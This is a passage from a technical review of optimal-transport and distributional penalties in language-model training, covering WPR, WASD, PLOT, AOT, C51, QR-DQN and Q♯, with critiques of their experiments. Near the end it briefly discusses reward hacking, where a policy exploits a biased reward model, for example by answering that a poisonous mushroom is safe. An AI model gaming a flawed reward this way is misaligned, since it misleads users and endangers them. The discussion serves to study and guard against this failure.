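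If the distance between any two different tokens were 1, EMO's extra term would be 1 − π(y*), the total variation distance from the example. Ren and colleagues do not report a run with these uniform distances, so their results do not show how much the embeddings contributed.

### A Wasserstein penalty for RLHF

The example of cat, kitten, dog and table comes from Na and colleagues, who use embeddings in the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Their method, Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), replaces the reverse KL at each token with the Sinkhorn distance, whose entropy term is weighted by 1/λ. The cost c(y, y′) is the Euclidean distance between the reference model's embeddings of tokens y and y′.

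Using this distance in reinforcement learning requires a penalty for each token that the policy samples. The dual form of the transport problem supplies this penalty by assigning each token y a value, φ(y), which is the rate at which the distance grows as the policy moves probability onto y. Only differences between these values matter, because adding the same number to all of them changes nothing.

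Under the exact Wasserstein distance, with the transport costs given earlier, the penalty on "kitten" is 0.2 higher than on "cat" for policy A, and the penalty on "table" is 1 higher than on "cat" for policy B. The reverse KL penalties, log(π/π_ref), differ by 5.67 in both cases.

Training subtracts βφ(y) from the reward of each sampled token y, and PPO otherwise works as usual. Although φ depends on the policy, the code can treat it as constant and still get the correct gradient, because a small change in the policy changes the distance by the sum, over all tokens, of φ(y) times the change in y's probability.

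The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the prices by rescaling a matrix with entries K(y, y′) = exp(−λ c(y, y′)). The optimal plan has the form u(y) K(y, y′) v(y′). The algorithm sets every u and v to 1 and then repeats two steps:

u = π/(Kv), v = π_ref/(Kᵀu).

The first step makes each row of the plan sum to the policy's probability, and the second makes each column sum to the reference model's. The dual variable φ is then (log u)/λ. The published algorithm has a minus sign here, which contradicts the paper's proof and would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. Na and colleagues set λ to 100 and ran at most 10 rounds for summaries and 50 for chat.

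Two shortcuts make this practical. For each token, the matrix stores distances only to the 512 nearest neighbours, and all other tokens count as infinitely far away. At each position, the algorithm keeps the 128 most likely tokens under each model and the sampled token, and pools the rest into one dummy token, so each calculation involves at most 258 tokens. Training takes 2.5% longer per step than with a KL penalty, at 4.59 hours per thousand steps instead of 4.48. Peak GPU memory rises more, from 64 to 79 gigabytes, mostly to store the distances.

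### How seven penalties compared

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and to answer chat requests from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4o preferred each model's responses to those of the SFT model and to those of the model trained with a reverse KL penalty.

| Penalty | TL;DR, against SFT | TL;DR, against reverse KL | HH-RLHF, against SFT | HH-RLHF, against reverse KL |
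|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 84.8 | – | 82.8 | – |
| Forward KL | 31.6 | 4.0 | 80.8 | 56.4 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 54.0 | 20.4 | 74.4 | 42.4 |
| α-divergence, midway between the KLs | 72.4 | 30.4 | 79.2 | 52.4 |
| Total variation | 36.4 | 5.2 | 74.8 | 37.6 |
| Chi-squared | 90.4 | 54.0 | 79.6 | 34.4 |
| Wasserstein (WPR) | 92.4 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 61.6 |

WPR has the best figure in every column. Each figure comes from 50 prompts sampled five times, or about 250 comparisons, so its sampling error is about 3 points. The lead over reverse KL on Gemma-2B is larger than chance would explain, but this estimate of error does not include differences between training runs. On summaries by Gemma-7B, WPR won only 53.2% of comparisons with reverse KL, which is within sampling error of a tie. On chat with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, it won 56.0%.

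Na and colleagues chose β separately for each penalty from eight values, but their comparison with the other f-divergences has a serious flaw. For each sampled token, they subtracted β f(u)/u from the reward, where u is π/π_ref. Averaging f(u)/u over the policy's samples gives the right divergence, but putting f(u)/u in the reward gives the wrong gradient for every f-divergence except reverse KL. The k3 estimator has the same problem when it is used in the reward.

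For forward KL, f(u)/u is −(log u)/u. Under policy A, which has moved most of its probability from "cat" to "kitten", this weight gives "cat" a penalty of 48 and "kitten" a bonus of 0.17. Both push the policy further from the reference model. The correct gradient weight, f′(u) = −1/u, would give "cat" a bonus of 17. With chi-squared, f(u)/u gives "cat" and "kitten" the same penalty, 15.1, although one has become rarer and the other more common. These faulty gradients may be the main cause of the poor TL;DR results of forward KL and total variation, which Na and colleagues blame on exploding probability ratios. Only the comparison between WPR and reverse KL is a reasonable test of two distances.

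On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, WPR scored 4.27, the α-divergence 4.26 and reverse KL 4.00. On 5,000 programming problems, CodeGemma-7B solved 8.8% with WPR and 8.3% with reverse KL.

The experiments did not directly measure response diversity or use a gold reward model to test for overoptimisation. The closest measure of diversity is the average embedding distance between the ten most likely next tokens, which was 3.59 with WPR and 3.78 with reverse KL. Na and colleagues interpret the smaller distance with WPR as greater coherence, but it could also mean that the alternatives have become less varied.

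### Does WPR's penalty depend on meaning?

Some evidence suggests it can. Na and colleagues give an example in which the KL penalty was large but the WPR penalty was small, because probability had moved between tokens with similar meanings. They also compared responses from the tuned and reference models using BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. Greater similarity went with a lower WPR penalty, but the correlations were weak, at 0.22 on summaries and 0.17 on chat, compared with 0.17 and 0.02 for the KL penalty.

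On summaries, however, WPR's penalty had a correlation of 0.917 with the KL penalty. The results also depended heavily on the number of Sinkhorn rounds. With 5 rounds instead of 10, WPR's win rate against reverse KL fell from 60.8% to 32.8%, and with 30 rounds it was 53.6%. Na and colleagues say the win rate dropped at 5 rounds because the algorithm had not converged sufficiently, but 10 rounds may also be too few.

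If the training costs were on the same scale as the reported distances between likely tokens, a typical cost was about 3.6. At λ = 100, K for such a pair is exp(−360), so for many rounds the plan moves almost no probability between different tokens. Ignoring the other tokens in the two Sinkhorn steps gives, after n rounds,

φ ≈ [(n − 1) log(π/π_ref) + log π]/λ.

Apart from the small log π term, this is a reverse KL penalty whose strength depends on the number of rounds. For summaries, with β = 0.05 and 10 rounds, its strength would be 0.0045, close to the 0.005 that Na and colleagues chose for reverse KL. With 5 rounds it would be less than half as strong, which could explain the sharp fall in the win rate. For chat, its strength would be about a quarter of what they chose for reverse KL.

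This calculation depends on the scale of the costs, and the paper's convergence plot is evidence against it, because it shows the prices levelling off. A good test would be to repeat the training with the costs shuffled among pairs of tokens. If WPR did equally well, its gains could not come from the meaning of words.

WPR's win rate against reverse KL rose with λ, from 55.2% at λ = 10 to 56.4% at 50, 60.8% at 100 and 61.2% at 200. The paper is also inconsistent about what a small λ does. The appendix correctly explains that it makes the transport plan more spread out and less sensitive to the costs, because the entropy term has a weight of 1/λ. The main text says that it makes the plan too sharp.

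### Distillation with shuffled costs

Na, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, tried shuffled costs in distillation. Their method normally takes the costs from the teacher's embeddings.

A plain Sinkhorn distance is unsuitable for this because its minimum is a blurred copy of the teacher. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "cat" and "kitten", the cost between them is 0.2 and λ is 10. If the teacher always writes "cat", the student with the smallest Sinkhorn distance gives "kitten" a probability proportional to exp(−10 × 0.2), which works out at 12%. *WASD* removes this bias by using the Sinkhorn divergence:

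S(π, q) = W_λ(π, q) − ½ W_λ(π, π) − ½ W_λ(q, q),

where W_λ is the Sinkhorn distance. With suitable costs, S is zero only when the student matches the teacher.

The main test of the costs was distilling a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with about 0.1 billion. Responses were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a response shares with a reference answer. The scores are averages over five sets of instructions and three training runs. The AMiD baseline uses the same training framework without transport costs.

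| Objective | Average ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| AMiD | 23.36 |
| Sinkhorn, all swaps cost the same | 22.08 |
| Sinkhorn, shuffled embedding costs | 23.47 |
| Sinkhorn, embedding costs | 23.94 |

With shuffled costs, each token is still close to some tokens and far from others, but these distances have nothing to do with its meaning. About three quarters of the gain over uniform costs remains after shuffling. The other 0.47 points are the best evidence so far that the meaning in embeddings helps, although the shuffled runs varied by about 0.26 points.

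This work also measured diversity, defined as low overlap in wording among a model's own outputs. At the same level of diversity, students trained with the Sinkhorn divergence generally had better ROUGE-L scores than students trained with other divergences as the sampling temperature varied. The diversity measure does not show whether the ideas varied.

The method took about twice as long to train as the baselines, but it still led on one test when the baselines were trained for the same amount of time. Its lead was smaller with newer models. For a Qwen2.5 student with 1.5 billion parameters, its win rates on three instruction tests were 0.4 to 1.4 points higher than AMiD's.

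### PLOT and the length of an embedding

Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PLOT*, add a transport loss to existing methods such as SFT and DPO. The loss measures the distance between the model's token distribution and a target built from preference data. They describe the method as aware of meaning, but its cost is

c(y, y′) = | ‖e(y)‖ − ‖e(y′)‖ |,

the difference between the lengths of two embeddings. This puts all tokens on a line, which makes the Wasserstein distance easy to compute, but it discards the direction of each embedding. Two unrelated tokens with embeddings of the same length cost nothing to swap, while two synonyms with different lengths do not.

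The target is odd too. For each token, Zhu and colleagues subtract its frequency in rejected responses from its frequency in preferred ones, giving a difference d. To make all the values non-negative, they add m, the size of the most negative difference, and then rescale. Because the differences sum to zero, the target probability of each token is

1/N + d/(N m),

where N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens, so even a token with d = m gets a probability of only 0.0016%. The target is therefore almost uniform over the vocabulary, and no model that writes sensible text could come close to it.

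Even so, adding the loss lowered attack success in every case tested. Zhu and colleagues tried all 72 combinations of three models, four training methods and six ways of eliciting harmful answers. For Llama-3.2-3B with DPO, the average over the six attacks fell from 13.7% to 10.3%. When they replaced the embedding costs with a cost of 1 for every swap, which turns the loss into total variation, the average was 10.7%, so nearly nine tenths of the improvement did not depend on embeddings.

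Zhu and colleagues also tried other distances from the same target. Jensen-Shannon helped less than transport, and KL produced infinite values, which they attribute to the tiny probabilities in a large vocabulary. Their construction also gives the token with the most negative difference a target probability of exactly zero, which is enough to make reverse KL infinite.

The cause of the improved safety remains unclear. A run with an exactly uniform target would show whether the preference data in the target matters. In the published examples, the model trained with the extra loss refuses harmful requests more often, but the experiments did not test whether it also refuses harmless ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its win rate was 14.1%, compared with 13.6% for DPO alone and 17.9% before training.

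### Comparing whole responses

EMO, WPR and WASD compare possible next tokens after the same preceding text, so they can count "kitten" as a substitute for "cat", but not "it did not pass" as a paraphrase of "the test failed".

One partial remedy is to compare tokens by their hidden states, the internal representations a model computes in context. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) does this, but uses the transport plan to weight each token in preference training, not to measure distance from the reference model.

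*OTROPE* (2026) defines transport costs between whole prompts and responses, using an embedding of the full text. It uses responses written by one model to estimate how well another would perform. For long responses, the probability ratios between two models are often close to zero, which leaves ordinary reweighting with almost no usable data. Transport can still match responses with similar meanings. This would also be useful in a tuning penalty, but *OTROPE* only evaluates models.

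A penalty on whole responses would need a reliable measure of how much two texts differ in meaning. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) tested how embeddings changed when a word in a sentence was replaced with a synonym or antonym, or preceded by a negation. The antonyms and negations changed the embeddings less than expected in every model tested, possibly because the altered sentences still shared most of their words with the originals. Comparing whole responses could therefore recognise more paraphrases and still miss a reversal of meaning.

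### Opposites can be close together

The same problem affects individual tokens. "Hot" and "cold" appear in almost the same contexts, such as "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains that standard embedding models therefore place them close together. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) notes that opposites often fall in the same cluster of token embeddings because they belong to the same subject.

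Raising the similarity threshold may not keep opposites out. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, built a large graph of Turkish synonyms and report that a higher threshold often fails to do so. Measuring similarity in a model's later layers may not help either. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found modest differences between synonyms and antonyms at the embedding layer of Pythia models, but these differences disappeared from cosine similarity in later layers. A trained probe could still detect the relation in specific internal activations.

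Digits probably have the same problem. "Take 2 tablets" and "take 8 tablets" are both plausible sentences, so training is unlikely to place the embeddings of 2 and 8 far apart, although the difference in dose could matter greatly to a patient.

For example, suppose someone asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat. The reference model answers "unsafe" with probability 0.9 and "safe" with probability 0.1. The reward model is slightly biased toward reassuring answers and scores "safe" 0.3 higher. If the embedding cost between the words is 0.2 and β is 0.8, moving probability to "safe" incurs a penalty of 0.16 per unit, which is less than the 0.3 gain in reward. By the relocation rule for a Wasserstein penalty, the optimal policy always answers "safe". Under total variation with the same β, the penalty would be 0.8 per unit and no probability would move. Under reverse KL, the probability of "safe"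 would rise only from 10% to 14%.

A larger β would prevent this reversal, but it would also discourage harmless swaps between synonyms that are just as far apart in the embedding space, because an embedding cost is the same for any two swaps of equal distance.

None of the papers on EMO, WPR, WASD and PLOT reports a test of whether training reversed negations, swapped opposites or changed numbers in otherwise similar responses. The closest evidence comes from arithmetic. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma student trained with WASD solved 24.9% of school maths problems, compared with 24.5% for AMiD, so embedding costs did no visible harm there. But in distillation the teacher's distribution still identifies the right digit. An RLHF penalty has no such target, and an error in the reward model can reward the wrong digit.

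A direct test would use questions whose answers depend on a negation, an opposite or a number. Researchers could train one policy with reverse KL and another with an embedding-based distance until both reached the same reward, then count how often each reversed a correct answer from the reference model.

If embedding costs caused more reversals, developers could change the costs and keep the distance. Counter-fitting adjusts embeddings to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart, but it needs lists of both. Tosun and Ezerceli instead trained a classifier to separate synonyms, antonyms and words of the same category, such as two colours. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 90% over the three classes. A classifier like this could assign a high cost to opposites, but it would need to cover the model's vocabulary, including word fragments that have no meaning by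 themselves.

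## What do distances between reward distributions add?

The distances in this section compare only the distributions of scores, not the text that was scored. Transport between scores needs no embeddings, because the distance between two scores is the difference between two numbers.

A half-written response has a distribution of scores because the model could finish it in many ways. If a model completes the same half-written proof ten times, a checker might accept six attempts, scoring them 1 and the rest 0. PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the average future reward at each token, which is 0.6 in this example. A distributional critic instead predicts the probability of each score, 0.6 for a 1 and 0.4 for a 0.

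### Learning a prediction from a later prediction

Distributional reinforcement learning grew up on video games. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, predicted the return, which is the sum of all future rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1. The return obeys the equation

Z(x, a) = R + γ Z(x′, a′),

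where Z(x, a) is the random return after action a in situation x, R is the immediate reward, and x′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The two sides have the same distribution. For a language model, x is the text so far and a is the next token.

A learner can therefore take one step, scale its prediction for the next situation by γ, add the reward and use the result as a training target, which is called the Bellman update. The learner doesn't have to wait until the end of the game, but the target is itself a prediction. Repeated updates converge to the correct predictions if each update reduces the distance between any two sets of predictions by a fixed factor, and whether that happens depends on which distance measure is used.

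Suppose that two predictions allow only returns of 1 and 0, and that one assigns a probability of 0.6 to a return of 1 while the other assigns 0.5. With no immediate reward and a discount factor γ of 0.9, an update changes the return of 1 to 0.9 but does not change the probabilities.

| Distance between the predictions | Before | After 1 update | After 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.035 |
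| Square root of Cramér | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.059 |
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| KL | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The largest Wasserstein distance over all situations and actions shrinks by at least a factor of γ, and the largest root-form Cramér distance by √γ. KL and total variation don't change when outcomes move closer together, because they depend only on probabilities.

This guarantee holds for a fixed policy. Bellemare and his co-authors show that no distance between distributions provides it when the learner always picks the action with the highest predicted average. Suppose one action always returns 0 and another returns 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability, for an average of 0.01. If the prediction for the second action is 0.02 too low, the learner picks the first. The predicted return one step earlier then changes from an even chance of 1.01 or −0.99 to a certain 0,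 a Wasserstein distance of 1. The predicted averages still converge.

The guarantee matters less for language models than for games. A response ends after a limited number of tokens, so for a fixed policy, exact updates reach the true distribution after as many rounds as there are tokens. This holds for any distance measure, even with γ = 1.

### Learning from one outcome at a time

A different problem with using the Wasserstein distance as a training loss is that training usually provides only samples from the true distribution to compare with, often one at a time.

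Take the proof that succeeds 60% of the time, and let θ be the predicted probability of success. The Wasserstein distance from the truth is |θ − 0.6|, which is smallest at θ = 0.6, as it should be. A single attempt, however, yields either a 1, at distance 1 − θ from the prediction, or a 0, at distance θ. The average loss over attempts is

0.6(1 − θ) + 0.4θ = 0.6 − 0.2θ,

which keeps falling until θ reaches 1. Training on single samples thus produces a critic that is certain of success. With the Cramér distance, which squares the gap, the average loss is

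0.6(1 − θ)² + 0.4θ² = (θ − 0.6)² + 0.24,

with its minimum at 0.6. Forward KL from the samples, the usual cross-entropy, also gives 0.6.

*The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) proves that the bias is general. Larger batches reduce it but don't remove it. With six samples per batch, the best prediction in this example is 2/3. If the true probability is 0.9, the best prediction with batches of five is still 1. The EMO loss, which favoured always writing "kitten", has the same fault.

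They also trained a network to predict a probability distribution over a song's release year, from 1922 to 2011. Minimising the Wasserstein distance to the actual year gave much larger errors than minimising the KL divergence or the Cramér distance. The Cramér distance gave the smallest errors in years, while KL gave the actual years a slightly higher likelihood.

### Fixed scores or movable ones

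Bellemare, Dabney and Munos proposed C51, which uses a KL loss instead of the Wasserstein loss. C51 gives each action a probability for each of 51 evenly spaced returns. After a Bellman update, the outcomes fall between these grid points, so C51 splits each outcome's probability between the two nearest points. On a grid with points at 0.5 and 1, an outcome of 0.7 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, which keeps the average at 0.7. C51 then minimises the forward KL from this adjusted target to the prediction.

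So the shrinking argument fails for the loss that C51 uses. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) closed part of this gap in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that splitting outcomes between neighbouring grid points gives the closest distribution on the grid in Cramér distance, and that the update followed by the split still shrinks the root form of that distance by √γ. They proved convergence from samples for a rule that blends the old prediction with the target, but left the KL version open and suggested minimising the Cramér distance directly.

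Quantile regression reverses the design. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, fix the probabilities and let the returns move. Their network outputs N returns of equal weight, each aimed at a quantile, the value below which a given share τ of outcomes falls. The loss for a prediction θ and a sampled return z is

τ(z − θ) if z is above θ, and (1 − τ)(θ − z) if it is below.

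For τ = 0.9, the quantile loss penalizes underestimates nine times as heavily per unit as overestimates, so it is minimized when 90% of samples lie below the estimate θ. Each sample gives an unbiased estimate of this loss's gradient. The quantiles at the midpoints of N equal probability intervals are the N equally weighted points closest to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance, so minimizing the quantile loss at those midpoints gives the Wasserstein solution without using the Wasserstein distance to samples as the loss.

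For the proof, five quantiles settle at 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average to the correct value of 0.6. Four would settle at 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average to 0.5. Using too few quantiles can therefore distort the average even when training works perfectly.

These are the original results on 57 Atari games, as percentages of a human player's score. DQN is the standard method that predicts only the average.

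| Method | Prediction | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | average return | 228 | 79 |
| C51 | probabilities of 51 fixed returns | 701 | 178 |
| QR-DQN | 200 movable returns | 915 | 211 |

The median is a safer guide than the mean, because one game can change the mean a lot. C51's published mean was at first 1,010%, and capping the length of play in one game reduced it to 701%.

These agents still choose actions by the average of the predicted distribution, so it is not obvious why predicting the whole distribution should help. In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) gave ordinary and distributional learners identical experience. They prove that when each situation has its own stored prediction, many distributional updates, including one that descends the Cramér distance, produce exactly the same averages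 as ordinary learning, and therefore the same choices. Where the two differ, the distributional learner can do worse. The gains on Atari must then come from how predicting a distribution affects the training of a neural network, so they are a weak guide to what would happen in a language model.

### Comparing preferred and rejected responses by rank

*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) introduces Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), the best-known use of a transport cost between scores in preference tuning. DPO compares each preferred response with the rejected response to the same prompt, whereas AOT compares the distribution of rewards across all preferred responses with the distribution across all rejected ones. AOT involves no critic, and its reward is log(π/π_ref), DPO's implicit reward without the factor β, rather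 than a score from an outside judge.

The goal is first-order stochastic dominance: at every percentile, the preferred responses should score at least as high as the rejected ones. The worst preferred response should beat the worst rejected one, the median should beat the median, and so on. Counting the percentiles that fail would give gradient descent nothing to follow, so AOT replaces the count with a smooth penalty:

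∫ h(Q₊(t) − Q₋(t)) dt, with h(x) = log(1 + exp(−βx)),

where Q₊(t) and Q₋(t) are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses at percentile t. For a convex h, this integral equals the cheapest transport cost between the two groups when moving a score u to a score v costs h(u − v). On a line, the cheapest plan matches scores in order, so the code only has to sort both groups and compare equal ranks.

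Suppose three preferred responses score 2, −1 and 0.5, and the rejected responses to the same prompts score 0, 1 and −2. DPO compares the two responses to each prompt, which gives differences of 2, −2 and 2.5. AOT sorts each set of scores first, so it compares −1, 0.5 and 2 with −2, 0 and 1, which gives differences of 1, 0.5 and 1. With β = 1, the average loss is 0.78 when the scores are compared by prompt and 0.37 when they are compared by rank. AOT's condition already holds because all the sorted differences are positive, even though the model scores the rejected response to the second prompt higher than the preferred one.

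In exchange, this version works without pairs. For datasets with one rated response per prompt, Melnyk and colleagues split the responses at the median rating into preferred and rejected groups. But DPO's unknown constant, β log Z, cancels only between responses to the same prompt. Ranking responses across prompts leaves the constants in, so a high rank may reflect an unusual prompt rather than a better response. A paired version of AOT computes the log-odds of the preferred response against the rejected one within each pair, and trains the model so that its distribution of log-odds dominates the reference model's.

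The model is Merlinite-7B, tuned on about 60,000 preference pairs. The table gives the AlpacaEval score and accuracy on GSM8K. For AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared the responses to 805 questions against reference answers. IPO and KTO are two other methods related to DPO.

| Method | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 17.1 | 45.2 |
| KTO | 24.9 | 53.9 |
| DPO | 27.4 | 52.0 |
| IPO | 27.7 | 52.3 |
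| AOT, paired | 29.9 | 53.1 |
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3 | 51.8 |

With 805 questions, each AlpacaEval score has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so the unpaired version's lead over DPO is probably real, while the paired version's lead is less certain. The methods mostly scored about the same on five other benchmarks. Oddly, the unpaired version did best even though the data was paired. One possible reason is that ranking uses information from the whole batch, and AOT did improve with larger batches. Sorting a small batch also gives biased estimates of the percentiles, which is a milder form of the problem with single samples.

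AOT's transport cost falls as the preferred scores move further above the rejected ones, so training widens the gap. Despite its name, the cost does not measure how close the two sets of scores are. Like DPO, AOT relies on β to stop the widening, and all the main runs used β = 0.01. At that value, the push to widen the gap is still more than half its initial strength when the gap reaches 100 nats.

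### Q♯ and the chance of a high score

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use a distribution of rewards to find the optimal policy under a reverse KL penalty, without changing the reference model's weights. A second model, often with only 1 billion parameters, predicts the final reward if the reference model were to finish the response from a given token. The method then reweights each possible next token:

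π*(token) ∝ π_ref(token) × E[exp(z/β)],

where z is the predicted final reward. This is the familiar formula for π*, applied one token at a time. It is exact because adding a token to a text has no random effect.

The formula depends on the whole distribution of z, not just its average. In an example from the paper, one first token always leads to a reward of 0.1. Another leads to a reward of 1 in 5% of completions and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.05. An earlier method, CD, puts the average inside the exponential and so favours the first token. With β = 0.1, Q♯ gives the first token a weight of e¹ = 2.7 and the second a weight of 0.05e¹⁰ + 0.95, or about 1,100. The second is the better choice because the policy also uses the formula to choose later tokens, and so reaches a successful completion 99.9% of the time.

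The reward distribution also explains why Q♯ can stay closer to the reference model. Suppose one token leads to a correct answer in 50% of completions and another in 90%. At β = 0.1, CD multiplies the odds in favour of the second token by e⁴ ≈ 55, while Q♯ multiplies them by only 1.8. The policy has plenty of ways to succeed after either token, so there is little reason to change the reference model's preference between them.

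Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on maths with two Llama models of 8 billion parameters. The accuracies are for single answers.

| Model and test | Reference | CD | Q♯ | KL, CD | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.80 | 8.69 |

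Q♯ is at most 2.2 points more accurate than CD, but its KL is less than half of CD's in every row. The original CD also learns from a fixed dataset, whereas Q♯ collects new text as its policy improves, so the formula may not explain the whole difference.

None of this depends on a Wasserstein or Cramér distance. Q♯ fits its predictions by maximum likelihood to the rewards of finished responses, which is a forward KL fit, and it makes no Bellman updates. When rewards are 0 or 1, the average reward is the chance of success, which determines the whole distribution. When Zhou and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with squared error, accuracy on held-out training problems fell from 82.3% to 81.4% on GSM8K and from 67.4% to 65.4% on MATH. Squared error on a 0-or-1 reward is the Cramér distance up to a constant factor, so this test compares forward KL with Cramér and doesn't show whether learning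 a distribution is better than learning a mean. It used only about 750 held-out GSM8K problems, too few to make a gap of 0.9 points convincing.

The predicted distribution does not depend on the penalty strength β, so a developer can train the predictor once and choose β afterwards.

### Quantile critics for language models

Later work uses quantiles in the critic of PPO-style training. *DVPO* (2025) attaches several small output layers to a shared network. Each layer predicts a set of quantiles, and the critic averages these sets to reduce the effect of any one outlying estimate. *DFPO* (2026) also computes each token's advantage separately for each quantile, as the reward plus the quantile for the next text minus the quantile for the current text. *PlanU* (2025) uses quantiles outside training, to help a language model plan when its actions have uncertain results.

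Suppose a critic predicts returns of 0, 0 and 1 before a token and 0, 1 and 1 after it. The ordinary advantage is the rise in the average, 1/3. The quantile version is the change in each quantile, 0, 1 and 0, which shows that the improvement is in the middle one. The average of these changes is also 1/3. If training uses that average, a quantile critic can help only by predicting it more accurately, and Lyle's results are a reason not to assume that it does. A fair test would hold the policy update fixed and change only the critic's loss.

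A bigger change is to use the quantiles unequally. Truncated quantile critics, which *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes for control tasks, discard the highest few quantiles before averaging the rest, to counteract critics' tendency to overestimate.

### Bad tails, confident errors and repeated answers

If a reward model predicts a distribution of scores, dropping the highest scores before averaging could help against reward hacking. Suppose the model predicts five equally likely scores for each of two responses: 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 3 for the first, and 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for the second. The first has the higher average, 0.80 against 0.64. Without each response's top score, the averages are 0.25 and 0.60, so the second ranks higher. A developer could also send responses with widely spread scores, like the first, to human raters.

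This works only if the error shows up as spread. If a reward model has learned to favor long answers, all five scores of a padded answer rise together, and dropping the top one doesn't correct the error. Dabney and colleagues stress that a return distribution describes randomness in the outcome, not uncertainty about the estimate, so a critic can predict a narrow range of high scores for text unlike anything in its training data. Disagreement between DVPO's output layers might reveal this uncertainty, but averaging them discards that information. The tails are also the hardest part to learn from limited data, and *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is little theory on the sampling error of learned quantiles.

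Whether to trust the upper tail depends on where the reward comes from. With a reliable proof checker, a policy should pursue even a 5% chance of success, and dropping the top quantiles would hide it. With a learned reward model, errors are concentrated among the highest scores, and Q♯'s exponential magnifies them. At β = 0.1, a token that has a 0.1% chance of leading to a mistaken score of 2, and otherwise leads to 0, gets 22 times the weight of a token that always leads to a score of 1. A grid with a highest score, like C51's, rules out the heavy-tailed errors that can defeat a KL penalty altogether, but a policy can still learn to favor overrated responses within the grid.

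A distance between reward distributions also cannot keep a policy close to the reference model or preserve its variety. In the three-response example, a policy that keeps both correct responses and a policy that gives only the rare correct response both always earn a reward of 1, so the Wasserstein and Cramér distances between their reward distributions are zero. Yet the second policy is much further from the reference model in reverse KL and repeats a single response. In Q♯, the KL term used to derive the formula keeps the policy near the reference model, and training a quantile critic without such a term would not prevent the policy from drifting.
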